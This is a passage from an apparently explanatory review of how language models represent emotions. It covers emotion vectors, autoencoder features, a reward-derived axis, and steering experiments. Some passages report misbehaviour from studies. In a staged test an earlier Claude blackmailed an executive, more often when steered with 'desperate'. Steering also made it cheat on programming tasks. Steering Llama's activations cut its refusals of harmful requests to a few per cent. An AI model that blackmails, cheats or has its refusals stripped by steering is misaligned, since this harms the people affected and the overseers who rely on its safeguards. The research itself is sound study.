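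They chose these names by looking at which emotions lay at either end, and did not calculate correlations with ratings. The order of the emotions along the first three components was quite stable from layer to layer, but this doesn't show what the components should be called. Happiness and surprise lie at one end of both the first and second components, and fear lies towards the other end of both. Someone who expected the second component to represent dominance could interpret it that way, but the same emotions would also fit other names. The third component places anger on the avoidance side, although angry people often confront whatever angered them.

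Reichman and colleagues also see support for constructionism in how widely information about emotion is spread across neurons. For the six emotions on Ekman's list, an average of 75 per cent of the neurons in a layer distinguished a given emotion from the others. But widespread activity can form a distinct pattern for each emotion, as in the brain, so this finding doesn't count against the theory of basic emotions.

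Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B represent emotions in a slightly curved space. They asked the models to name the emotion in Reddit comments and kept the activations from the correct answers. They trained a probe to distinguish each pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between them. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn the distances into a map, as Russell had done with people's judgements in 1980.

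The map looks like a V, with neutral comments at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. This shape makes sense if strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant states both tend to be activated. It differs from Russell's circle, which includes very calm states that are clearly pleasant or unpleasant. However, the curve is slight, and Choi and Weber consider the space almost flat. Hollowell found only a weak V in Gemma 2 27B, with a correlation of 0.24 between the second component and an emotion's distance from neutral valence.

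Choi and Weber compared their maps with people's ratings using 17 emotion words from a separate 1999 collection. They rotated and resized each map to fit the ratings as closely as possible, then checked whether it fitted better than maps with shuffled labels. It did in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. The test covers valence and arousal together, so a map that reproduced valence well and arousal badly could still pass.

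The distances between emotions can also support a categorical description. Choi and Weber measured these distances by how accurately probes could tell two emotions apart. In Gemma the accuracy averaged over 90 per cent, so most of the 20 emotions were almost equally far apart. Twenty points that are all equally far apart need 19 dimensions, the most that 20 points can need, and Choi and Weber calculated that Gemma's variation was spread over the equivalent of about 17 equal dimensions. This is probably due in part to the distance measure, because accuracy can't rise above 100 per cent however different two emotions are. Even so, the V describes only a small part of what the probes could distinguish.

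### Why agreement doesn't decide between the theories

Learning what emotion words mean helps a model predict human writing, because a frightened character will behave differently from a bored one. Knowing what the words mean includes knowing that joy is pleasant and terror is not, and that terror is more agitated than gloom. A map of their meanings should therefore show differences in valence and arousal.

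All three accounts of emotion allow for this. On Ekman's view, fear and joy are distinct kinds, but they can still differ by degree in other respects, just as mice, horses and elephants are separate species that people could rate for size. Dimensional theorists expect the two axes, and constructionists accept them as ingredients of an emotion. *Chapter 5: Dimensional Models*, from a university textbook, includes a map of feelings adapted from one that Barrett and Russell published together in 1998, with pleasantness and activation as its axes.

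Evidence favours one theory over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Suppose a reader initially thinks the three accounts are equally probable. The reader gives a model a 99 per cent chance of showing the two axes if the dimensional account is right, and a 95 per cent chance if either of the others is. Finding the axes then raises the probability of the dimensional account from 33.3 to 34.3 per cent. These figures are invented, but the change will be small whenever the result is very likely under all three accounts.

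A dimensional theorist could make a riskier prediction, for example that two axes reproduce nearly all the similarities among emotions. A correlation between one axis and a set of ratings doesn't test that prediction. The correlation can be high even when the axis captures only a quarter of the variation in the vectors, as in Claude and Gemma.

The theories also disagree mainly about what happens when someone is afraid, whereas the ratings and the models' maps concern what the word "afraid" means. Even a model's map that matched the ratings perfectly couldn't replace the reports of current feelings that Russell also used.

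Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that their account partly resembles the theory of constructed emotion, because a language model has no evolved circuits for emotion and learns its emotion concepts from culture and language. The two do agree on where the concepts come from, but that would be true of any model trained on human text, whether its map of emotions formed a circle, a V or separate clusters. The theory also depends on signals from the body, and they acknowledge that models have no body. A basic-emotion theorist can also agree that people learn the word "fear" from others while denying that they learn fear itself that way.

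### Whether convergence changes the argument

A defender of the dimensional account can reply that models from different companies repeatedly arrange emotions in much the same way. If the arrangement were an accident of training, it should vary between models. Reichman and colleagues also found that the directions for each emotion matched well between their constructed sentences and eight collections of human writing, with average similarities between 0.83 and 0.94, although the distances between emotions were sometimes badly distorted. This agreement suggests that the models have learned something real.

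Hollowell, for example, compared six models in fifteen pairs. For each pair, Hollowell used four-fifths of the emotions to find the rotation and change of scale that best turned one model's vectors into the other's, then used the same transformation to predict the vectors of the remaining emotions. Hollowell repeated this until every emotion had been left out once. Only one of the 2,565 predictions was closer to a different emotion's vector than to the right one.

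However, the same test succeeded every time with embeddings alone. Hollowell also compared stories on one set of 50 topics with stories on the other 50. A simple comparison of their words matched about 88 per cent of the emotions correctly, even after Hollowell removed the names of the emotions. The agreement between models may therefore come largely from the vocabulary that writers use for each emotion. Hollowell reads the geometry as "substantially inherited from lexicon and corpus", meaning from words and the texts they appear in.

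The six models were also far from independent. They share training data and a way of dividing text into tokens, and all of them processed the same stories by Claude. Google trained the two smaller sizes to imitate a larger model. Agreement among the six is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be. Models from other companies have less in common, but they too learn from large collections of human writing.

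The reply does succeed against a more sceptical view, that valence appears in these maps only because researchers put it there. Valence also appears in simple word embeddings and in models of different sizes and from different companies, and people presumably write about joy and terror differently because one is pleasant and the other is not. Choi and Weber also report a similar V in recordings of brain activity, which is harder to explain by shared vocabulary. But constructionists and basic-emotion theorists would also expect pleasantness and activation to affect the brain.

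Convergence between models would be more useful where the theories disagree. For example, separately trained models might all represent a sharp boundary between fear and anger in texts by many different writers, even though a comparison of the words showed only a gradual change. Vocabulary would not easily explain that result, and anyone who holds that emotions blend into one another would have to account for it.

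## Searches that do not begin with a list of emotions

The searches for emotion vectors started from a list of words, while a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of features without one. If a model has its own way of dividing up emotions, the dictionary seems a good place to look for it. But a dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, and a researcher has to decide which of them relate to emotion.

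### How an autoencoder learns its features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a list of coefficients z, replacing any negative ones with zero, and the decoder uses them to compute the reconstruction ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. Training adjusts both parts over a huge number of activations to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

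The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. The directions all have length one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients. Some designs replace the penalty with a cap on the number of features active at once.

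Suppose an activation is (3, 4). Two features pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct it exactly with coefficients of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. A single feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8) also reconstructs it exactly, with a coefficient of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. If activations like this one are common, training will tend to produce a dictionary that includes the single feature.

The formula contains no emotion words, labels or human ratings. If training produces one feature that responds to frightened characters and another that responds to angry ones, the difference can't have come from a researcher's list of emotions. The choice of training text still affects which features appear, as the missing features for refusal showed.

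### How the list comes back

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 26 emotion categories to select features. These appear to be Cowen and Keltner's 27 without sexual desire, which Wu and colleagues left out because it might lead a model to produce taboo content. For each category, they took words that people associate with its name, such as "joyful" and "joyous" for "joy". They ran the words through a Gemma and a Llama model and kept up to ten per category, choosing those whose features were most similar to the features of the category name. Every feature that any of these words activated became part of the model's "emotion space".

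In Gemma, the space contained 8,249 features for English and 7,947 for Chinese. Each set was about half of the dictionary's roughly 16,000 features, though it came from at most 260 words. Many of those features probably respond to something else about the words, such as being adjectives.

Wu and colleagues made a three-dimensional map of 9,215 English words and another of 6,780 Chinese words. They compressed the data with a method that can take labels into account, and they gave it the emotion labels. Each of the three dimensions correlated significantly with human ratings of both valence and arousal, and the researchers concluded that valence and arousal underpin the geometry of the space.

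The labels specified which words belonged together, but not that joy belonged near excitement, so the pleasant emotions are probably close together because of the features. The correlations are harder to interpret. If the method had put 26 tight clusters in arbitrary places, the map would in effect have only 26 points, and an axis would typically correlate with valence at about 0.2, positively or negatively, by chance. In a test that treats 9,215 words as separate observations, even a correlation of 0.05 would be highly significant, so most axes of an arbitrary map would pass.

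Features from the emotion space also predicted people's ratings of valence and arousal for large collections of words, and this result doesn't depend on the map. It shows that the features contain information about the two dimensions, much as a probe would, but the dimensions themselves came from the ratings.

In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) investigated why models often recognise anger but miss disgust. They gave seven models 9,870 texts, labelled by the people who had felt the emotions, and asked which of the six emotions on Ekman's list each text implied. For each emotion, they kept the most active tenth of the features, then ablated these one by one to measure how much the model's score for that emotion changed.

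Finally, they kept the features whose effects were concentrated on particular emotions. They converted a feature's effects on the six emotions into shares, p₁ to p₆, which add up to 1, and calculated the normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₆ log p₆) / log 6

H is 0 if the feature affects only one emotion and 1 if it affects all six equally. A feature for unpleasantness might affect anger, sadness, fear and disgust equally and have no effect on joy or surprise. Its H would be log 4 / log 6, or 0.77, so the procedure would probably discard it as too general. The selection favours features that fit the six categories over features that fit a dimension, so the surviving features' fit to the categories is not evidence against the dimensional account.

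An average of 251 features per model remained. Fear relied on a few features with strong effects, and disgust on a larger number of weak ones. Disgust and anger overlapped more than any other pair. On average, 12 per cent of the features selected for either emotion were selected for both. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating an emotion's features in the last layers could change around 80 per cent of the model's correct answers, so the model uses them when choosing among the six labels.

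The study also found divisions that weren't on the list. Shu and colleagues took the texts that a model had classified as joy, sadness or disgust and grouped them by which features were active. In some models, joy split into enjoyment of company or experiences and pleasure in achievement. Disgust sometimes split into revulsion at contamination and revulsion at how people behave. Most of the sad texts overlapped, with loss as the common theme. These subtypes are worth testing further, but the evidence for them is still weak, because the clustering method always returns as many groups as a researcher asks for and the researchers named the groups by reading examples.

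*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (Glover, 2026) used emotion labels only at the start. Glover ran Gemma 3 1B, a small model, on eight emotional texts, about hope, grief, rage, joy, fear, love, betrayal and awe, and eight neutral ones on subjects such as scheduling and cooking. Glover kept the 310 features that were strongly active on emotional text and almost inactive on neutral text, then dropped the labels and described each new experience by its pattern across all 310 features. Such a pattern could represent a blend of emotions, or a state that none of the eight labels fits.

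With so few texts, it is hard to separate features for emotion from features for anything else that distinguishes a passage about grief from one about cooking. The emotional texts probably contained more people, relationships and dramatic events. Keeman's paired scenes, in which the people and objects stay nearly the same, would have been a safer basis for selecting features. Glover sees an advantage in the fact that a text about grief also activates features for absence, memory and physical heaviness. This breadth may be useful for Glover's main purpose of storing a model's reaction to an event and adding it back to the activations later, but it makes the 310 features a poor guide to what the model treats as emotion.

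Glover's later processing also changed which emotions were similar. In the first map, love and betrayal were the least similar pair, with a similarity of 0.82. Glover then kept only the 50 features on which each experience differed most from the average, and rebuilt the vectors from those. Love was now unlike every other emotion, while awe, grief, fear and rage had similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 with one another. Glover describes these four as high-arousal emotions, though grief is often low in arousal.

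Glover's design could produce the most unexpected findings, because the patterns it recorded did not have to match any category. Shu and colleagues could discover subtypes within an emotion and overlaps between two emotions. But suppose a model grouped revulsion at contamination with fear, as reactions to bodily danger, and grouped revulsion at behaviour with anger. Their method would have shown only that disgust overlapped with both fear and anger. Wu and colleagues could mainly discover which of their 26 categories lay close together.

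None of these designs could find an emotional feature that the starting words or texts didn't activate. A researcher could instead start by grouping features that tend to be active together in a large collection of ordinary text, then check whether any group has to do with emotion. People would still name the groups, but they wouldn't have defined them in advance.

### Assumptions built into the dictionary

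Even a dictionary that nobody has filtered is only one of many possible dictionaries. Both descriptions of the activation (3, 4) reconstructed it perfectly. More generally, if D is a table of feature directions and R is any transformation that can be undone, then

h = Dz = (DR)(R⁻¹z)

The new directions DR and coefficients R⁻¹z describe the activation exactly as well as the old ones. Learning without labels therefore can't single out one set of parts unless the researcher assumes something more about them.

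An autoencoder tends to favour categories of emotion over continuous scales, even when the search doesn't begin with a list of emotions. It assumes that only a few features are present at a time, which is reasonable for terror or jealousy because most texts don't involve them. The assumption suits valence less well, because nearly every text about a person is at least slightly pleasant or unpleasant. Coefficients also can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs at least two features to cover a scale from −1 to 1. Even if a model represented pleasantness as a single line, the dictionary would still contain separate features for "pleasant" and "unpleasant".

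The number of features found for fear also depends partly on the size of the dictionary researchers chose to train. A small dictionary might have a single feature for fear, while a larger one might have separate features for stage fright, fear of illness and fear of heights, but no general one. Researchers call this splitting.

A related problem, absorption, follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose that fear adds (1, 0) to an activation and that panic, a kind of fear, adds a further (0, 1). The activation for a text about panic is then (1, 1). A general fear feature and a panic feature could reconstruct it with coefficients of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature in the direction (1, 1) could reconstruct it with a coefficient of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Because the single feature has the lower penalty, training may produce a "fear" feature that is active for every kind of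 fear except panic.

Testing Ekman's families of emotions with an autoencoder is risky. If irritation and fury belong to one family, a researcher might expect a general anger feature to be active for both. Its absence could mean that the model has no such family, or only that the specific features have absorbed the general one.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, set out what a proper hierarchy of features requires. For example, whenever the feature for a tennis racket is active, the feature for tennis should be too, and the two should tend to strengthen together. They tested autoencoders trained on images, including some designed to learn hierarchies, and found that absorption consistently damaged the hierarchies. In a milder form of the problem, the general feature stays active but weakens as the specific one strengthens.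 Their results are about images, but the sparsity penalty works the same way for text.

Marconato and colleagues argue that separating the underlying factors doesn't guarantee that they match the reader's concepts. A dictionary might therefore divide a model's activations correctly and still contain nothing that an English speaker would call fear.

### Features that recur

Two autoencoders that differ only in the random numbers they start from can learn different features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, accept this finding but argue that the differing results share a common core. They assume that a model builds every activation from a few members of a fixed set of "atomic" features. They prove that if these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, only one efficient dictionary exists. No other exact dictionary can use fewer features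 per activation, and one with fewer features in total must use at least twice as many at once for some activations.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is useful until the person wants to describe a tree without a sidewalk, which takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better over a wide range of scenes. By the same reasoning, a small autoencoder should learn the most common atomic features first, and larger ones should keep those and add others.

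The researchers tested this with autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two embedding models. About 70 per cent of the features in the dictionaries of roughly 4,000 reappeared in all five larger sizes. When they trained autoencoders on different collections of text, pairs of dictionaries shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features. For principal components, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15 per cent. The theory also predicts that general features lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough. Peng and colleagues found cases of this in hierarchies of places, species and prefixes, where the two largest dictionaries were best at recovering every level.

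To search for emotions, researchers could train many autoencoders of different sizes, from different random starts and on different texts, and keep only the features that recur. If a general anger feature and separate features for irritation and fury all recurred, that would be much better evidence that these emotions form a family than a single autoencoder can give.

Recurrence has limits as evidence, however. Autoencoders that all assume sparsity could all divide a continuous scale of pleasantness at the same points. The theory also applies only to features that vary separately in the training text. Between 41 and 74 per cent of the features were not common to both collections of text, so which features appear depends a good deal on the text the autoencoder is given. Peng and colleagues also did not test emotions.

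Stable features may also be smaller than the concepts that people have words for. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compares stable units in Gemma-2-2B with sememes, which are basic units of meaning. A single unit rarely matched a sememe, but several units together often did. If fear is also represented by several units together, a search for a single fear feature will fail even in a model that recognises frightening texts well.

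### Neurons as ready-made parts

Neurons avoid some of these problems because they are already part of the model, so their number and identity don't depend on a penalty, a dictionary size or the random start of a second network. Researchers turned away from neurons because of cases like one Anthropic (2023) describes, in which a neuron in an image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

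In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread such examples. Cammarata blames them mostly on flaws in the design of early image models and on weak tools for studying those models. In image models with ordinary later improvements, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports Cammarata's estimate that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in language models have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, since a neuron may do different things in each case. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis.

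Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, interpret a neuron by what it adds to the model's activations instead of by what makes it active. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Similarly, a neuron that was active for exams, spiders and unpaid bills would look incoherent if judged by those topics, but it would have a single effect if it always made words about worry more likely.

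Even if each neuron is easy to interpret, a model may use many at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer of a large Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9 per cent. But inneratom-ai applied the same limit to 23 models and found that larger ones need more neurons per token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. In a large model, fear could involve hundreds of interpretable neurons, and someone would have to decide which to group together.

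Researchers who search neurons also have to choose which emotions to look for. Shu and colleagues describe earlier work that found neurons associated with particular emotions, with some overlap between anger and disgust. The overlap appears in both those neurons and Shu and colleagues' autoencoder features, which suggests that it isn't an artefact of autoencoders. However, both studies used separate labels for anger and disgust from the start.

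A complete inventory of a model's parts might reveal emotional groupings that no one had set out to find, though researchers are not close to having one. Anthropic's interpretability team tried for years to decompose models fully, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has shifted its priorities towards research with nearer-term uses in safety.

### An axis derived from reward

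In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) arrived at valence by studying reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries out actions and those that earn a reward become more likely. They built a maze whose squares contained card index, ruler or receipt emoji, which have no obvious emotional associations. One emoji brought a reward, another a penalty, and the third a very small penalty. At each step the model read a description of the neighbouring squares and replied with a compass direction. The researchers called the rewarded emoji "Gold" and the punished one "Mold", but the model never saw those names.

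After training a small Qwen model, the researchers averaged its activations over routes that ended on Gold and subtracted the average over all other routes. They did the same for Mold, and the two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. The subtraction explains part of this, because it would give a cosine of −0.5 even for three unrelated groups of equal size, where −1 means exactly opposite. The researchers therefore also subtracted the average of the third group alone from those of Gold and Mold. The resulting vectors still pointed in nearly opposite directions, although three unrelated groups would give a cosine of +0.5 in this calculation.

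Outside the maze, adding the Mold vector made a model's wording more negative, lowered its stated confidence, and made it refuse requests and go back on its own reasoning more often. On unrelated questions, the Gold direction was more active when the model answered correctly. Han and colleagues call the line between the two vectors a "functional welfare axis", an estimate of how well the system is doing relative to its goals.

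The researchers then compared this axis with emotion vectors like those from the Claude study. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reports that Gold fell on the pleasant side of the first component and Mold on the unpleasant side. Vectors extracted the same way before the maze training did not show this pattern.

The match is valuable because the new axis was derived without emotion words or stories. If valence were only a by-product of the word list, we would not expect an axis from a maze of office supplies to line up with it. The effects also remained after the emoji were swapped, so they can't come from a hidden association with rulers. There are two conditions for calling a division the model's own, and the harder one to meet has been recovery by a search that wasn't given the division. The match is the best evidence so far that valence meets this condition.

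However, the alignment is only partial. Williams puts the cosine between the reward axis and the first emotion component at 0.12, which means that about 1.4 per cent (0.12²) of the axis's squared length lies along that component. Two random directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.02, so 0.12 is higher than expected by chance if activations fill the space evenly. But activations are unevenly spread, which makes chance matches more likely.

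An axis that overlaps this little with valence can still rank emotions perfectly by pleasantness. Suppose each emotion is represented by two numbers, where the first is valence and the second is something on which emotion words don't differ, such as whether a task is complete. The axis (0.12, 0.99) gives joy, at (1, 0), a score of 0.12 and fear, at (−1, 0), a score of −0.12. Every other emotion would fall in between according to its valence, although nearly all of the axis represents something else. A close match between emotion scores and valence ratings would therefore not show that the axis and the valence direction are the same.

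The two searches are also not fully independent. The Gold and Mold vectors have similar effects in models that have never seen the maze, including base models, and Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning uses an axis that is already there. A base model can only have learned that axis from predicting text, which is also how it learned what "joy" and "terror" mean. People write about success in pleasant words and about failure in unpleasant ones, so a link between outcomes and emotion words could come from the vocabulary people use. Reward may not be essential, since the effects largely persist when the researchers replace reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.

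The axis may also represent success more than pleasantness. Williams points out that people can get what they strongly wanted, know that they have got it, and feel little pleasure. A researcher could separate the two with stories in which success feels bad or failure feels good, such as a candidate who wins an election and dreads taking office, or one who loses and is relieved. If the reward axis varied with the result and the first emotion component varied with the feeling, they would represent related but different distinctions.

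A reward also has only a sign and a size, so this search could recover an axis with two ends but not fear and anger as separate kinds, however sharply the model distinguished them. To test basic-emotion theory as fairly, researchers would need a maze with different kinds of penalty. For example, some penalties could come from a threat that the model can escape, and others from an opponent that takes what it has earned. If the two kinds of penalty produced different directions, and these aligned with the vectors for fear and anger, the search would have recovered the distinction without starting from either word.

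## What steering and ablation can settle

A division counts as the model's own only if the model uses it, and steering seems to be the most direct way to test whether it does. Suppose that researchers add the "desperate" direction to Claude's activations and Claude then cheats more often on programming tasks. Something in the model must respond to that direction, whatever list the word "desperate" came from. On this argument, the starting taxonomy matters much less than it seemed to, because steering with a division the model doesn't use would have no effect.

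Adding a vector can change a model's behaviour even if the behaviour depends on only one of several properties that the vector combines. For small changes, adding a vector v changes a behaviour by roughly g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + …, where each g is the behaviour's sensitivity to one of the numbers in the activation. Suppose the activation has three numbers, for valence, arousal and something peculiar to each emotion, and the behaviour depends only on valence, with g = (2, 0, 0). Adding "blissful" at (3, 1, 2) raises the behaviour by 6, and adding "hostile" at (−3, 2, 1) lowers it by 6. A researcher with a list of 35 emotions could therefore find 35 vectors that steer the model, even though only valence has any effect.

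### Steering Claude's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors influence which activities Claude Sonnet 4.5 says it prefers. They wrote 64 activities and had the model choose one from every pair, presented in both orders. They used these choices to calculate an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for each activity. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

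They then measured how active each emotion vector was while the model read about each activity. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74). To test whether the vectors also influenced the choices, the researchers split the activities in half. They added a vector to the tokens describing the activities in one half, left the other half unchanged, and ran all the choices again.

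The steering experiment used 35 vectors. "Blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen over another would be chosen 77 per cent of the time after gaining 212 points, and 15 per cent of the time after losing 303. The vectors that had tracked preference most closely before steering also tended to have the largest steering effects, with a correlation of 0.85.

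This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's choices. All 35 had the same strength, so a general disturbance can't explain why some raised the scores and others lowered them. For "blissful" and "hostile", steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers, although the vectors tracked preference about equally well in the other layers.

However, the steering was very strong, with each added vector half as long as a typical activation. When Sofroniew and colleagues added "blissful" at a strength of 0.3 and asked what defrauding elderly people is like, the model called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from the model losing track of what the activity was.

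### How much of this is valence

"Blissful" is among the most pleasant words on the list and "hostile" is unpleasant, so valence alone might produce this pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude rate the valence of all 171 emotions and compared the ratings with how closely each vector tracked preference. The correlation was 0.76, so valence accounts for about 58 per cent of the variation. They conclude that valence largely explains the link between the vectors and preference.

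That comparison concerns the correlations from before the steering. A regression could apply the same check to the steering effects themselves:

effect of emotion e = a + b × valence of e + remainder

If the remainders are no larger than the differences between repeated runs, valence alone explains the results and the 35 emotion names add nothing. If "hostile" reliably lowers the scores more than an equally unpleasant emotion such as "miserable", then something besides valence matters, though it could be arousal or dominance rather than hostility as a category.

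The published correlations give a rough answer. If the steering effects depended linearly on valence alone, they would correlate with the earlier tracking exactly as strongly as valence does. The correlation is 0.76 for valence and 0.85 for the steering effects, which suggests that something else contributes. But the 0.76 seems to cover the whole list, while the researchers chose the 35 steered emotions to include strong positive and strong negative associations with preference. A wider spread usually raises a correlation, so the correlation for valence among those 35 could well be 0.85 or more.

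Valence is especially likely to matter for preferences, because a preference is a judgement about what is better or worse. Other behaviour is therefore a harder test of whether valence explains the effects of steering. In a staged scenario, an earlier version of Claude blackmailed an executive in 22 per cent of runs without steering, 72 per cent with "desperate" added, and none with "desperate" subtracted. Valence can't be the whole explanation here, because adding "happy" and adding "sad" both made blackmail less common.

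Adding arousal doesn't help much if each axis only raises or lowers the blackmail rate. "Happy" and "sad" lie on roughly opposite sides of both axes, so they should then have opposite effects. A more complicated rule might work, but the rule that only unpleasant, activated states encourage blackmail conflicts with the result for nervousness, which is both. Subtracting the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, and the steered model sounded confident and expressed few moral reservations.

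This is the best evidence in the Claude study that particular emotions matter beyond their valence and arousal. It is only suggestive, because it concerns one kind of scenario and the researchers did not choose "nervous" and "desperate" to match on either dimension.

### Steering along two dimensions

Directions for valence and arousal can steer a model too. Sun and colleagues added their arousal axis to Llama 3.1-8B while it answered a standard set of harmful requests. At the highest strength, refusals fell from 87 to 5 per cent, but between 29 and 71 per cent of the outputs under arousal steering were no longer normal text. Refusals fell to 60 per cent at a strength of 0.3, and to 82.5 per cent at 0.1, where nearly all the text was normal. Lowering arousal made the model refuse more of the harmful requests and many harmless ones.

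Arousal also affected sycophancy, measured as how often the model agreed with an opinion the user had stated. On a set of political questions, agreement fell from 78 to 61 per cent with lower arousal and rose to 84 per cent with higher arousal. Valence affected both behaviours less consistently. Sun and colleagues report that the effects carry over to two Qwen models. In the larger one, refusals ranged from 67 to 95.5 per cent depending on arousal, and almost all the text stayed normal.

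They explain these effects by the words a model uses to refuse or comply. A model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final activation h and a vector u for that word. Adding αv to the activation changes the word's score by α(v·u). If v leans towards the vector for "Here" and away from the one for "can't", adding it makes compliance more likely, whatever else v represents. In Llama, "I can't" appeared in 77 per cent of refusals and in no compliant answers. The vectors for typical refusal words leaned towards the unpleasant and calm side, and those for compliance words leaned towards the pleasant side.

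Sun and colleagues tested this by fixing the scores of 21 such words at their initial values for the whole answer. Without steering, this cut refusals from 86.5 to 26 per cent, while fixing 21 random words changed nothing. Refusal clearly depends on these words, but it is less clear that steering works through them. Lowering arousal still raised refusals from 26 to 44 per cent with the scores fixed, compared with a rise from 86.5 to 90 per cent when the scores could change. The refusal and compliance words also differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal, although arousal had the more consistent effect. Sun and colleagues allow that other mechanisms may be involved.

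If the explanation is even partly right, it weakens the argument from intervention. Raising arousal could reduce refusals only because "can't" is a low-arousal word, even if arousal plays no part in how the model classifies requests as harmful.

The same study also steered Llama with vectors for six emotions. Adding anger, disgust, excitement, fear, joy or sadness at a strength of 0.3 raised refusals of harmful requests from 86.5 per cent to between 92.5 and 98.5 per cent. A basic-emotion theorist could cite the anger vector and a dimensional theorist could cite the arousal axis, since both had real effects on the same model. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) also tested dominance, which improved the success rate of AI agents by 28 per cent, more than valence or arousal did.

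The results for the six emotions don't fit the results for the two axes. Excitement is pleasant and highly activated, so it should have reduced refusals, but it increased them. This may be because the six vectors were computed against a baseline of neutral comments, so they all include whatever distinguishes emotional comments from neutral ones. That shared part might raise refusals whichever emotion the vector is for. The two axes largely lack it, because Sun and colleagues removed the average of the emotion vectors before finding them.

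Another direction, derived for refusal itself in earlier research, is nearly perpendicular to the plane of valence and arousal, at an angle of 86.5 degrees. Steering with it at a strength of 0.3 still cut refusals to 2 per cent. Very different directions can therefore change the same behaviour, so a successful steering experiment doesn't show which of them the model normally uses.

### What random controls rule out

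Sun and colleagues also steered with random directions, which shows whether any push of the same size would have worked as well. Refusals stayed within 2 or 3 per cent of their usual rate. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) used both random directions and directions perpendicular to the emotion vectors as controls in models that read images and text. Adding or subtracting an emotion vector selectively changed how strongly the model predicted that emotion, and neither control reproduced the pattern.

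*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) used a fear direction to steer a model on a task unrelated to emotion, judging from photographs whether buildings were safe after earthquakes. Without steering, the model identified 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and raised no false alarms. With the fear direction, which was derived from photographs without structural damage, it identified 28 of the 37. A happiness direction and a random direction of the same length had no significant effect. The fear direction made the model more likely to call a building unsafe but no better at detecting damage. Zhou's figures imply that the steered model also wrongly flagged about 10 of the other 28 buildings.

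Comparing the fear direction with a random one rules out a general disturbance as the cause of the effect, and comparing it with the happiness direction rules out emotion in general. Neither comparison rules out unpleasantness, because fear is unpleasant and happiness is pleasant. A direction for anger would be a better comparison because anger, like fear, is unpleasant and high in arousal, but it tends to make people take more risks rather than fewer.

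Other designs have the same limitation. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) derives a single direction from all its pleasant and unpleasant passages, so it can't reveal a difference between fear and anger. Choi and Weber steered with directions for particular emotions, such as joy, but had people judge only how pleasant or unpleasant the resulting text was. A direction labelled "anger" could pass that test even if it represented only unpleasantness.

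In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used ablation as well as steering. In two small Qwen models, they removed everything in an activation that lay along any combination of eight emotion directions. They then had the models classify texts as positive or negative.

When directions are removed, a random control should match the size of the change as well as the number of dimensions. The eight emotion directions sum to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. In the smaller model, removing them took away 4.7 per cent of the activation's squared length, while removing seven random dimensions took away only 0.8 per cent, because activations extend much further along the emotion directions than along random ones. Khan and colleagues therefore reduced the emotion removal for each text until both changes were the same size.

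| Model | Texts | Accuracy lost after full removal (points) | Extra loss compared with random removal of matched size (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Tweets | 9.33 | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | Tweets | 9.67 | 1.10 |
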